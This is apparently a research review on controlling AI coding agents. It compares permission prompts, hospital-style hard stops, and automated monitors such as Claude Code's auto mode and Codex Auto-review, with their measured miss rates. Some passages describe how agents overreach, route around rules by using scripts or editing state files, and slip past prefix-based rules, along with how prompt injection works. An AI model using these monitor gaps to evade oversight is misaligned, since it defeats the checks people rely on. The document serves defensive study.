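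This pattern favours the overload explanation, but it comes from comparing clinicians, not from changing how many reminders each one received. In addition, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which simple overload would not predict.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign that acceptance of six newly introduced reminders declined over time. This seems to conflict with the three-week phone experiment, in which students caught fewer dangerous requests as the study went on. Perhaps the clinicians had already learned to dismiss reminders in general, so they paid little attention to new ones from the start. The results also vary between settings. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

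The typical clinician accepted 0.0% of drug alerts, so the rate could hardly fall further. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% and physicians 0.2%. At these rates, the alerts did little but take up time, whether clinicians ignored them out of fatigue or because nearly all of them were irrelevant.

A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue, though researchers often treat it as proof. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, and that definition only counted alerts. They recommend looking for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. For an AI agent, that would mean measuring how often people catch planted prompts when they start using the agent, and again after several months.

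People's own reports of fatigue aren't a reliable sign of whether they still read the prompts. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the current system had no effective alerts, "so we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved". Someone who has stopped reading prompts may not find them tiring. Clinicians in the same study quickly dismissed alerts that came at the wrong moment. One described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and getting an alert about updating the patient's resuscitation status.

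Repeated alerts are one of the easier problems to fix. If a developer has already approved an identical command in the same project and nothing relevant has changed, the system can reuse that approval, because a second prompt is unlikely to get a more careful answer.

### A randomised trial of blocking

If clinicians override warnings about dangerous orders too often, an obvious solution is to block those orders, which is called a hard stop. A warning that the clinician can override is a soft stop. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested a compromise that Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the trial, calls a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed it.

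The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. An alert about this combination should have justified a block if any alert did, because patients who take both drugs are much more likely to have bleeding complications, and Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to the nearly hard stop or to the existing procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. Clinicians gave the desired response, not reordering the drug within ten minutes of the alert, to 111 of 194 alerts in the nearly hard stop group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%).

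The block clearly changed what clinicians did, but the trial did not compare blocking with warning alone, because the control group also had a pharmacist's help. The ten-minute limit may also have exaggerated the difference. If a pharmacist persuaded a doctor to change an order half an hour later, the trial would not have counted the change as a success.

The university's review board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the nearly hard stop group had received their treatment late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reported delays of up to three days. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block was so obviously effective that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

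Clinicians in the nearly hard stop group dropped the order after 111 of the 194 alerts. If they had responded like the control group, they would have dropped it after about 26. By this rough estimate, the block led to about 85 extra dropped orders and four known delays, or about one known delay for every 21 extra dropped orders.

The trial didn't measure how many of those 85 orders would have caused serious bleeding, so we can't tell whether this was a good trade-off. It counted changes in behaviour without checking whether dropping the order was right for the patient. About 300 patients a year received both drugs at Penn's hospitals, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The review board's decision to stop the trial was understandable, but the results don't show that the block did more harm than good.

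### Hard stops that people accept or avoid

Later research supports hard stops in general but leaves the main question open. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes Yale researchers' review of 32 articles, which found that hard stops improved care or patients' health in most of the studies that measured these outcomes. Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops. Three favoured hard stops and one found no difference, but none of the four compared how often patients came to harm.

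*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, another systematic review, found evidence from randomised trials only for alerts that interrupt the clinician. Passive alerts, which people can ignore, also had positive results, but only in non-randomised studies. So there is reasonable evidence that interrupting or blocking changes decisions, but much less evidence on whether a block protects patients better than a well-designed warning.

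Some clinicians found ways around the hard stops. In one of the Yale team's studies, a hospital required doctors to state the purpose of chemotherapy before they could complete a note. Documentation didn't improve, and doctors said they avoided the template. In another, researchers suspected staff of entering false data to stay below the level that triggered a block. In a third, many clinicians took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment even when that made the record contradictory. A block can therefore slow people down and also make an organisation's records less reliable.

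People accepted hard stops more readily when hospitals consulted them, tested several versions and responded quickly to complaints. One study attributed the success of its hard stop partly to how rarely it appeared.

A hard stop on duplicate laboratory tests shows how a block can allow exceptions. According to *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, Procop and colleagues made doctors phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. Doctors called for only 3% of the alerts, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time. The low call rate may mean that the rule was nearly always right, or that some doctors gave up on tests they needed because phoning was a nuisance. But a doctor with an urgent reason could get an answer from a person, and a repeat test is usually easier to do without than an antibiotic.

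### Exceptions when the agent is wrongly blocked

A blocked AI agent can usually find another method, so the hospital evidence applies mainly to actions with no substitute, such as an urgent software release or a payment due that day. The harm from mistakenly blocking one of these actions depends on how quickly someone can lift the block.

In the earlier worked example, a monitor that can't ask anyone should block above a 0.5% probability of harm, because a mistaken block wastes only five minutes. If the developer has to wait four hours for an exception, the threshold rises to about 19%. With that wait, if the probability of harm is between about 0.9% and 70%, asking a careful reviewer first would be better than allowing or blocking the action. An organisation that can't provide quick exceptions should therefore block less and ask reviewers more often, provided that they catch most harmful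 actions.

It is better to grant an exception to a block only when the person supplies something that anyone with a good reason can easily provide, such as the ticket that authorises the deletion, and to have someone available to check it. If one click lifts the block, people will probably treat it as another warning to dismiss. Relying on inconvenience can delay people who have a good reason as well as those who don't, as Strom's trial shows.

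Like clinicians who work around alerts, an agent trying to finish a task may look for a route that a rule doesn't mention. If a rule names one deletion command, the agent may delete the same files with a script. It is safer for an organisation to write a rule that forbids the effect, such as removing anything from the shared server, and to have the monitor check each new attempt against it.

Larger organisations may send exceptions and doubtful actions to a security team. That team would work much like the analysts in a security operations centre, who sort through alerts from software that looks for signs of attack. An alert can correctly report activity that turns out to be harmless, as when an administrator runs a tool that attackers also use, and the analyst may have to ask the administrator before closing the case. With the monitor error rates and base rate from the earlier example, agents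 that propose 100,000 actions a day would trigger about 480 alerts, only about 80 of them for harmful actions. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 40 hours of work a day, enough for five full-time analysts. If the monitor blocked first and the team saw only the cases where the agent found no other route (three in seven in OpenAI's very small snapshot), the work would fall to about 17 hours a day.

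## How automated monitors decide, and what tests show they miss

The calculations so far describe a monitor with only two numbers, its miss rate and its false-block rate. Both rates depend on what information the monitor receives about each action and how it handles uncertain cases. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review differ in both respects. Their developers have explained how they work and published error rates for them, and independent researchers have tested auto mode on harder cases.

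### How auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode puts each action through a fixed series of steps, and the first step that applies decides the outcome. The series begins with rules that the user or their organisation has written. A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule sends it to the user, and an allow rule lets it run. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends allow rules that would permit almost anything, such as one for every command beginning with "python". Anthropic explains that otherwise the commands most capable of doing damage would never reach the monitor.

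If no rule applies, an action that only reads information or edits a file inside the project folder runs without review. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists exceptions, including the folder where git keeps the project's history and the scripts that run whenever a terminal opens. Edits to these go to the monitor because they could corrupt the project's records or change the agent's own settings.

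Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, also goes to the monitor. The monitor is a second language model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. In the version that Anthropic described in March 2026, it works in two stages. The first is a quick filter that gives only a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter finds no problem, the action runs. Otherwise, the monitor reviews the same material again with instructions to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action runs. Most actions pass the filter, so few need the slower second stage.

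The monitor checks each action against more than 20 built-in rules, which forbid actions such as irreversibly destroying data, weakening security or bypassing a review. It is instructed to judge what an action would do, regardless of how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor should assess the script's contents.

Anthropic divides these rules into soft denies and hard denies. A user can lift a soft deny by asking for the exact action or by adding a written exception, but nothing the user says lifts a hard deny. The built-in hard deny covers data exfiltration, or sending code or secrets outside the systems the organisation trusts. Anthropic says a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The two kinds correspond to a hospital's soft and hard stops, except that lifting a soft deny takes a specific request instead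 of a click.

An administrator shouldn't rely on soft denies to bind everyone, because a developer's own exception can override the organisation's soft deny. Ask rules can also miss commands because they match the start of a command, so a rule for "git push" misses the same push if the agent puts an extra option between the two words. Anthropic suggests adding a small program that inspects the full text of each command.

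### What the monitor does not receive

The review requests that Claude Code itself sends to the monitor contain the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. They don't include the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. Phone users refused about half as many permission requests when the app gave a reason, and a language model may be just as easy to persuade.

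Tool results can contain text from strangers. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or file, hoping the agent will follow them. These instructions can't mislead the monitor directly if it never reads them. A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. When the monitor received the agent's messages and the tool results as well, it did worse on real cases of overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

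If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, a monitor without this information can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. It also can't tell which folder a command will delete if the command uses a variable whose value came from earlier output. Auto mode blocks that kind of deletion by default. Anthropic says the block clears if the agent retries with the exact path written into the command. Blocking is a good choice here because the agent can supply the missing fact without anyone having to answer a prompt.

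Anthropic has since used ordinary software to give the monitor some facts it used to lack. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the monitor. It also checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted.

An agent can hand part of a job to a second agent, called a subagent. The subagent's instructions come from the first agent but appear where a user's request normally would, so a task the user never authorised can look authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the handover, the subagent's actions along the way, and its work at the end.

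### What happens after a block

When the monitor blocks a command, the agent receives a refusal instead of the command's result, along with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. The reason is now usually just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explained in September that the monitor in most sessions scores an action's severity and doesn't write an explanation. A rule name helps the agent choose an alternative less than an explanation would. If the monitor returns no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

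Users can see recently blocked actions in a list and approve one so that the agent may retry it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on.

These limits are loose enough that random mistakes will rarely trigger them. A monitor with a false-block rate of 0.4% would review about 5,000 harmless actions, on average, before making 20 mistakes. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of it blocking any given three harmless actions in a row would be about one in 16 million. But real mistakes come in clusters. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the monitor lacks information about the organisation's systems, as when it treats a company's own storage as an outside destination. In that case, the prompts that follow will mostly concern harmless actions, and adding the storage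 to the list of trusted systems will help more than answering them.

### Auto-review starts with a sandbox

Codex's sandbox limits what the main agent can do without review. Under Auto-review, a second agent answers in the user's place, but only when the main agent asks to leave the sandbox, for example to visit a new website.

According to Trębacz and colleagues, the two agents are kept separate because developers optimise the main agent to finish tasks, which pushes it to treat a permission boundary as another obstacle. The review agent only has to decide whether one action should run. As of April 2026, it used GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at both detecting risks and working out what the user intended.

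OpenAI's review agent receives more information than Anthropic's monitor. According to OpenAI, it sees the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact request, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only lookups, though it rarely does. It could therefore find out where "job abc123" came from, but because it sees tool outputs, instructions planted in them can reach it. Anthropic's experiments support withholding tool outputs from its own monitor, but they may not apply to a reviewer that can check facts for itself.

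After a refusal, Codex passes the reviewer's reasons to the main agent and instructs it not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer option or stop and ask the user. Codex ends the current turn, meaning the work between two user messages, after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

A user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the review agent checks that retry too. It takes the approval into account and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. Both products therefore now have some blocks that a user's approval cannot lift. These protect against careless approval, but a user with a good reason for the action has to look for another way to do the job.

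### The developers' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI measured the error rates in this part on their own products. Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions and reported results for the quick filter alone and for the two stages together.

| Test set | Measure | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
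| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also allows some harmful actions that the filter had caught. One option is to ask a person whenever the two stages disagree. We can estimate whether that is worthwhile using the costs from the worked example and its assumed base rate of ten harmful actions in 10,000.

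The filter would flag about 849 harmless actions and nine harmful ones. The reasoning stage would then clear about 809 of the harmless actions and one of the harmful ones. An action on which the stages disagree would therefore have about a 0.13% probability of being harmful, almost exactly the escalation threshold for a careful reviewer. Asking would do no better than allowing, even if the reviewer stayed careful through 810 prompts about actions that one stage had already misclassified. If harm were ten times as severe, asking would be the best choice with a reviewer who caught more than about 70% of the harmful actions. With a less attentive reviewer, it would be better to follow the filter and block.

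The 17% figure represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which a monitor may also find harder to catch. The test used the March version, which ran on the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the current rate may be different. In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the commands in its comparison with 1,053 paid testers, but those commands were clearly dangerous.

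Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Its 9.7% miss rate is lower than the 17% for Anthropic's monitor, but that monitor also did better on artificial cases than on real ones. This is a reason to expect Auto-review to miss more in ordinary work, although the comparison between Anthropic's two test sets is rough because they cover different kinds of harm.

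False-block rates are also hard to compare, because they depend on which actions are counted. Auto-review refused 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox, but only 0.07% of all the agent's actions, including those that never needed review. Some of those refusals may have been correct, because OpenAI used requests that people had approved, and people sometimes approve harmful actions.

Both companies also report that adversarial testing found harmful actions their monitors approved, and that they have worked to fix the weaknesses. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because the model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

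### When the monitor misreads consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

Asking a person makes the most sense when the only doubt is what the user meant. A monitor that judged danger and consent separately could block dangerous actions that the user clearly didn't request, and ask about dangerous actions that the request might cover. The question would be short and specific, such as "Do you want to overwrite the login branch on the shared server?"

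Auto mode can lead to the same question indirectly, because the agent may ask the user after an action is blocked. The user's reply can lift a soft deny if it names the action and its target. A bare "yes" shouldn't be enough, because the monitor doesn't receive the agent's question. Having to write "force-push the login branch" resembles the dialog designs that required retyping and kept people's attention in experiments, although users could defeat the purpose by pasting a sentence the agent wrote for them.

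### Requests with missing details

The first independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), concentrated on unclear consent. The researchers wrote AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts for DevOps work, which covers building, deploying and running software. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left out which targets it covered, how far the effects could spread or how risky the work was. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with an answer key.

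Auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful actions, partly because 36.8% of all the actions were edits to files inside the project, which never reach the monitor. The miss rate was highest, at 92.9%, when the agent had to clean up leftover files from earlier builds. The usual command-line tool was sometimes missing, so the agent edited the files that record the system's state and got much the same result.

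Version control works for undoing edits to ordinary source code, but it works less well for a file that other software reads and acts on, because that software may have already acted on the edit by the time the old text is restored.

Among the 160 actions it did receive, the monitor missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different workloads. Anthropic took its cases from its employees' real work, where requests vary in clarity, while AmPermBench contains only requests that are unclear by design. For the same reason, 81% is not an estimate of how much auto mode misses in everyday use.

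The monitor blocked 29.7% of harmful actions and 31.9% of harmless ones, so a block was not a useful sign of harm. In signal detection terms, its sensitivity (its ability to tell the two apart) was about zero, so making it stricter would not have helped.

These requests lacked information from the user, which is easiest to get before the work starts. Claude Code stopped overreaching in Qu and colleagues' tasks once the requests included explicit limits, so one question about scope at the beginning could replace many doubtful decisions later. However, Anthropic says that auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. That is sensible when the task is clear, but the agent should ask first when it receives a request like those in AmPermBench.

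### One command with two possible effects

More detail from the user can't help when the danger is in a file that neither the user nor the monitor has read. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild the project. The agent proposes "make clean && make", a standard pair of commands that follow instructions in a file called a Makefile. In one project the Makefile deletes only the build folder, but in another it deletes the source code and the project's history. A monitor that judges only the command's text has to give the same answer for both projects, so it will be wrong about one of them.

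To measure this problem, they built pairs of tasks. Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request, command and project files, but in the twin the program that the command runs does no damage. The harm is always the loss of a file that the request doesn't mention. Blocking a safe twin is certainly a mistake, so it clearly counts as a false block. A monitor that blocks everything would do well on the dangerous tasks but fail on all the twins.

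The 102 pairs are based on 13 small projects from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The damaging code is in a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program that the agent can't easily read.

Wu and colleagues also built a system, called Caper, that runs each command before deciding on it:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the sandbox in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, records what happens and withholds the output from the agent.
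3. Software condenses the record into a short report of files changed, secrets read and connections attempted.
4. A separate model compares the report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows it, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

The report is essential because a raw record is too long and mostly irrelevant. On a larger set of tasks, the typical record was 62.5 kilobytes and the typical report was 0.9 kilobytes.

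| Check | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Auto mode with a GPT model as its monitor | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model without the report | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model with predicted effects | 3.9% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

For the second row, the researchers used Anthropic's auto mode software and rules, but with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor, the same model that Caper used. This makes the comparison between the two methods fairer, but the row is not a fair measure of auto mode as Anthropic supplies it, because Claude Sonnet 5 might have done better or worse. In this set-up, auto mode blocked the damaging command in 3.9% of dangerous tasks and the equivalent command in 3.9% of safe twins, so it did not distinguish between them.

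Without the report, Caper's model prevented much of the harm, but only by also blocking many harmless twins. Showing it the full conversation instead of the command alone cut harm from 44.1% to 17.6% but raised the share of twins it blocked from 52.0% to 61.8%. Having a model read the scripts and predict their effects cut harm further but didn't reduce false blocks. It blocked every twin whose program was compiled, because it couldn't read the code to rule out damage. Only observing the real effects reduced both harm and false blocks.

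Surprisingly, when the model received the report and the command but not the conversation, harm fell to 1.0% and the model blocked no twins, which is better than Caper's normal performance. In these tasks, a vanished source file is suspicious whatever the user said, and the conversation may only have given the model reasons to excuse it. The conversation is still necessary in ordinary work, where users sometimes ask an agent to delete source files.

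### Limits of running a command first

The 1.0% false-block rate is one blocked twin out of 102, and the tasks are small and artificial. Wu and colleagues also ran Caper on 682 tasks from SABER, an existing benchmark in which an ordinary development request can lead to harm if the agent carries it out carelessly. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no check, 14.8% with auto mode using the same substitute monitor, and 6.7% with Caper.

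Caper blocked at least one command in 79% of the SABER tasks. Many of those blocks were probably right, since every SABER task contains a trap. But the share of tasks the agent completed safely fell from 57.4% to 48.6%, and the share in which it declined or stopped to ask the user rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. Some of the safety came from leaving work unfinished, which the twin tasks alone would not have shown.

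Speed is not much of an obstacle to using Caper. A typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about as long as the same model took without the report. The snapshot and recording added half a second to each command that Caper allowed.

Restoring a snapshot undoes only changes inside the sandbox, which is a more serious limit. Caper cannot undo an email, a payment or a deletion on another machine, so it must keep the network off during the trial run. In the branch-deletion case, its report would show that the command tried to contact the team's server, but not which branches it would have deleted. The researchers suggest sending the traffic to a stand-in server that records each request and returns a placeholder answer. A program could also behave differently the second time it runs, or detect the sandbox and wait for the real run.

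Undoing damage afterwards is less effective than deciding before the changes take effect. The YOLO paper's system shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it reverse them. Of the 66 dangerous tasks where the agent reversed something, three ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 where it reversed nothing. The agent had the same evidence as Caper's model, but it had proposed the command itself and often saw nothing to correct.

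Auto-review was not part of the comparison. In its default sandbox, it reviews only requests to leave the project, and Wu and colleagues note that most of the harms in their tests happen inside the project. Caper and Auto-review would therefore cover different actions. An organisation could use trial runs for local commands and ask a human only about commands that reach other systems. The prompt to that person could include the effects report. "This deletes the source folder and the project's history" is much easier to judge than "make clean", although Wu and colleagues did not test the reports on people.

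### Predicting what a user would allow

Auto mode and Auto-review mostly block the actions they flag, and involve the user later if the agent can't continue. A monitor can instead prompt the user whenever its confidence is too low, as Wijesekera and colleagues' model for phone permissions did. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, using permissions for an AI assistant to share a user's personal data with another tool.

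Researchers asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding what it could share in areas such as travel, health and finance. They used 7,563 decisions from 181 of these people to build and test a model that predicts each person's decisions. The model combines a person's own past decisions with those of people who decided similarly, much as a streaming service recommends films.

When it had to decide every request, the model was right 85.1% of the time. A program that allowed every request would have been right 69% of the time, because people allowed that share of them. With no record of a person's earlier decisions, the model was right only 66.9% of the time. A record of one to four earlier tasks raised this to 77.7%.

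The model also gave a confidence score for each answer. When it decided only requests with a score of at least 0.91, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left 74.1% of requests to the user.

| Per 1,000 requests | Decides everything | Decides only when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the model | 1,000 | 259 |
| Wrong decisions by the model | about 149 | about 15 |
| Sent to the user | 0 | 741 |

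If users answered every prompt correctly, the stricter setting would need between five and six prompts to prevent one mistake. If each prompt takes a minute, the extra prompts are worthwhile when the average mistake wastes more than about five and a half minutes. But 741 prompts in 1,000 would bring back the approval fatigue that the model was meant to prevent.

When the model decided everything, it granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, or about 47 of every 1,000 requests overall. These mistakes are much worse than wrong refusals, because a user can correct a refusal by supplying the missing detail but can't take back a passport number once another company has it. A sensible design would therefore require much more confidence before sharing something than before withholding it.

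These figures probably overstate how well the model performs, because the researchers kept only the answers in which people said they would always or never share something. That removed the cases where people were unsure. As in the phone study, the model's answer counted as right if it matched what the person had said, so the figures don't show whether the model could recognise a dangerous request.

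Accuracy also varied between people. The model was right about 98% of the time for the fifth of users it predicted best and 70% for the fifth it predicted worst, so with a single confidence threshold the assistant would ask some people too often and others too rarely. People disagreed most about sharing account passwords, employment details and driving licence numbers, and least about sharing their music history. Other people's choices are therefore least useful for predicting a user's choices about some of the data that would be most harmful to share by mistake, so the assistant should ask before sharing that data.

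## Experiments in which people approve an agent's actions

In three experiments published between August and November 2026, people decided whether to approve an agent's proposed actions, some of which were harmful or unauthorised. They stopped between 14% and 76% of the harmful actions, depending on the study and the information in the prompt. In other experiments, people checked an agent's finished work and also missed many of the mistakes.

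### One dangerous command in a coding session

In the largest of these experiments, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, so their own projects were not at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command could not run even if the tester approved it.

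The testers refused it in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%).

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to show the planted prompt, and the testers who got through that many prompts may have been quick to approve from the start.

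Even if every tester had stayed as alert as people were at the beginning, they would have missed about five in six dangerous commands. Shorter sessions would therefore have raised the share they caught by only a few percentage points, leaving it below the 23% needed to justify a prompt in the worked example.

The comparison warrants caution because Anthropic used the result to justify a new default in its own product, and its article gives no examples of the planted commands. The monitor may have done well partly because its rules name the kinds of danger the study tested. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so we can't compare their false-block rate with the monitor's 0.4%.

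The low stakes probably made the testers careless as well. In the online-banking experiment mentioned earlier, using real passwords halved the share of people who ignored the signs of danger. If working on a real project also halved the testers' misses, they would catch about 57% of the dangerous commands. That rate would make some prompts worthwhile but would still be far below the monitor's 89%.

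### What a person adds to the monitor

An organisation could use both a monitor and a person, with the monitor blocking what it recognises as dangerous and the person deciding about the rest. Anthropic's figures include the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, so we can use them to estimate how much this would help.

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
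| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the monitor and the testers stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers therefore raised the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points.

People refused 14.6% of the commands that the monitor blocked but 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the monitor's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of six. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The commands that were hard for the monitor were also hard for people, as Sorkin and Woods's analysis of alarms and operators would predict.

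In ordinary use, those extra prompts would stop very few harmful actions. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the monitor would pass about 9,950, of which fewer than two would be harmful. A person who caught 5.2% of the harmful ones would have to answer more than 100,000 prompts to stop one.

The table suggests that the organisation would do much worse if the monitor instead asked about the actions it would otherwise block. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the monitor blocked. If the monitor had asked about all 937 and the testers had given the same answers, the overall catch rate would have fallen from 89.0% to 13.0%. But the testers saw ordinary prompts, and they might have looked harder if they had known that a monitor had flagged the command.

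### Everyday actions in plain language

The experiment in Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* gave some participants that kind of hint. The 113 participants were US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, in which it sorted out an inbox and calendar, got the user to the airport and finished the trip plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with budgeting.

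One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model had decided in advance which actions to allow and which to escalate, given the user's task and a neutral description of each action. The last group wrote its own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

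| | Asked about every action | Model chose what to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The first two groups directly test whether people decide better when they see fewer prompts. For one group, the model removed eight harmless prompts, which raised the share of prompts about overreach from 39% to 70%. This group was also told that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure an action fitted the request, so being asked was itself informative. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of eight, though the remaining prompts may have been harder. Yet they stopped no more overreach than the group that saw every prompt. That group did better by 5.7 points, a difference small enough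 to be chance.

Approval varied with the action. In the group that saw everything, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. About a third approved each of the other five actions, which included permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading the user's private messages.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a participant in Yan's study might have welcomed the phone call. If the call is excluded, the first group's catch rate rises to about 68%. But people also approved actions similar to ones they had said they didn't want when questioned before the simulated day. In the group with its own rules, 56 prompts were about actions that matched an earlier answer of "never", and people approved 24 of them.

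### Blocking or asking about the same ten actions

The model escalated all seven cases of overreach and three of the 11 necessary actions. Because Yan published the model's decision on every action, we can compare the results of asking about those ten with what would have happened if the system had blocked them.

| | Block all ten | Ask about all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach stopped, out of 7 | 7 | 3.8 |
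| Necessary actions completed, out of 11 | 8 | 10.7 |
| Prompts per person | 0 | 10 |

Asking people let the agent complete 96.9% of the necessary actions, compared with 73% for blocking, but stopped only about half of the overreach. For each person, asking saved about 2.7 useful actions that blocking would have lost and let through about 3.2 unauthorised ones. If we ignore the time people spend on prompts, blocking is better if an average unauthorised action does more than about 80% as much harm as losing an average useful one.

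The three useful actions differed greatly in importance, so averages don't show the best policy here. Two were moving a promotional email to the trash and deleting a duplicate copy of the itinerary, and a user could easily do without either. The third was booking a $35 ride to the airport for 6 a.m., and missing it could mean missing the flight. If the system had asked only about the ride and blocked the other nine actions, it would have protected the user from all the overreach with a single prompt, and only the email and the duplicate would have been left to clean up. A monitor would need to recognise that the user's request covered the ride and that losing it would be expensive, and Yan didn't test such a monitor.

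Blocking might also do better in practice than the table suggests. The simulated assistant followed a script, whereas a real agent could respond to a block by finding another route or explaining why the action was necessary. But seven cases are too few to show that the model would always recognise overreach. A model that caught only 65% of such actions would have about a 5% chance of catching all seven.

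### Rules that mostly said "ask"

Written rules could have blocked the overreach without any prompts, but people seldom wrote rules that did so. Of the 140 rules, 114 (81.4%) were "ask" rules, 16 were "never" rules and ten were "allow" rules. As a result, users were still prompted about most of the overreach, and they usually approved it. Of the 148 unauthorised actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 and 15 ran automatically.

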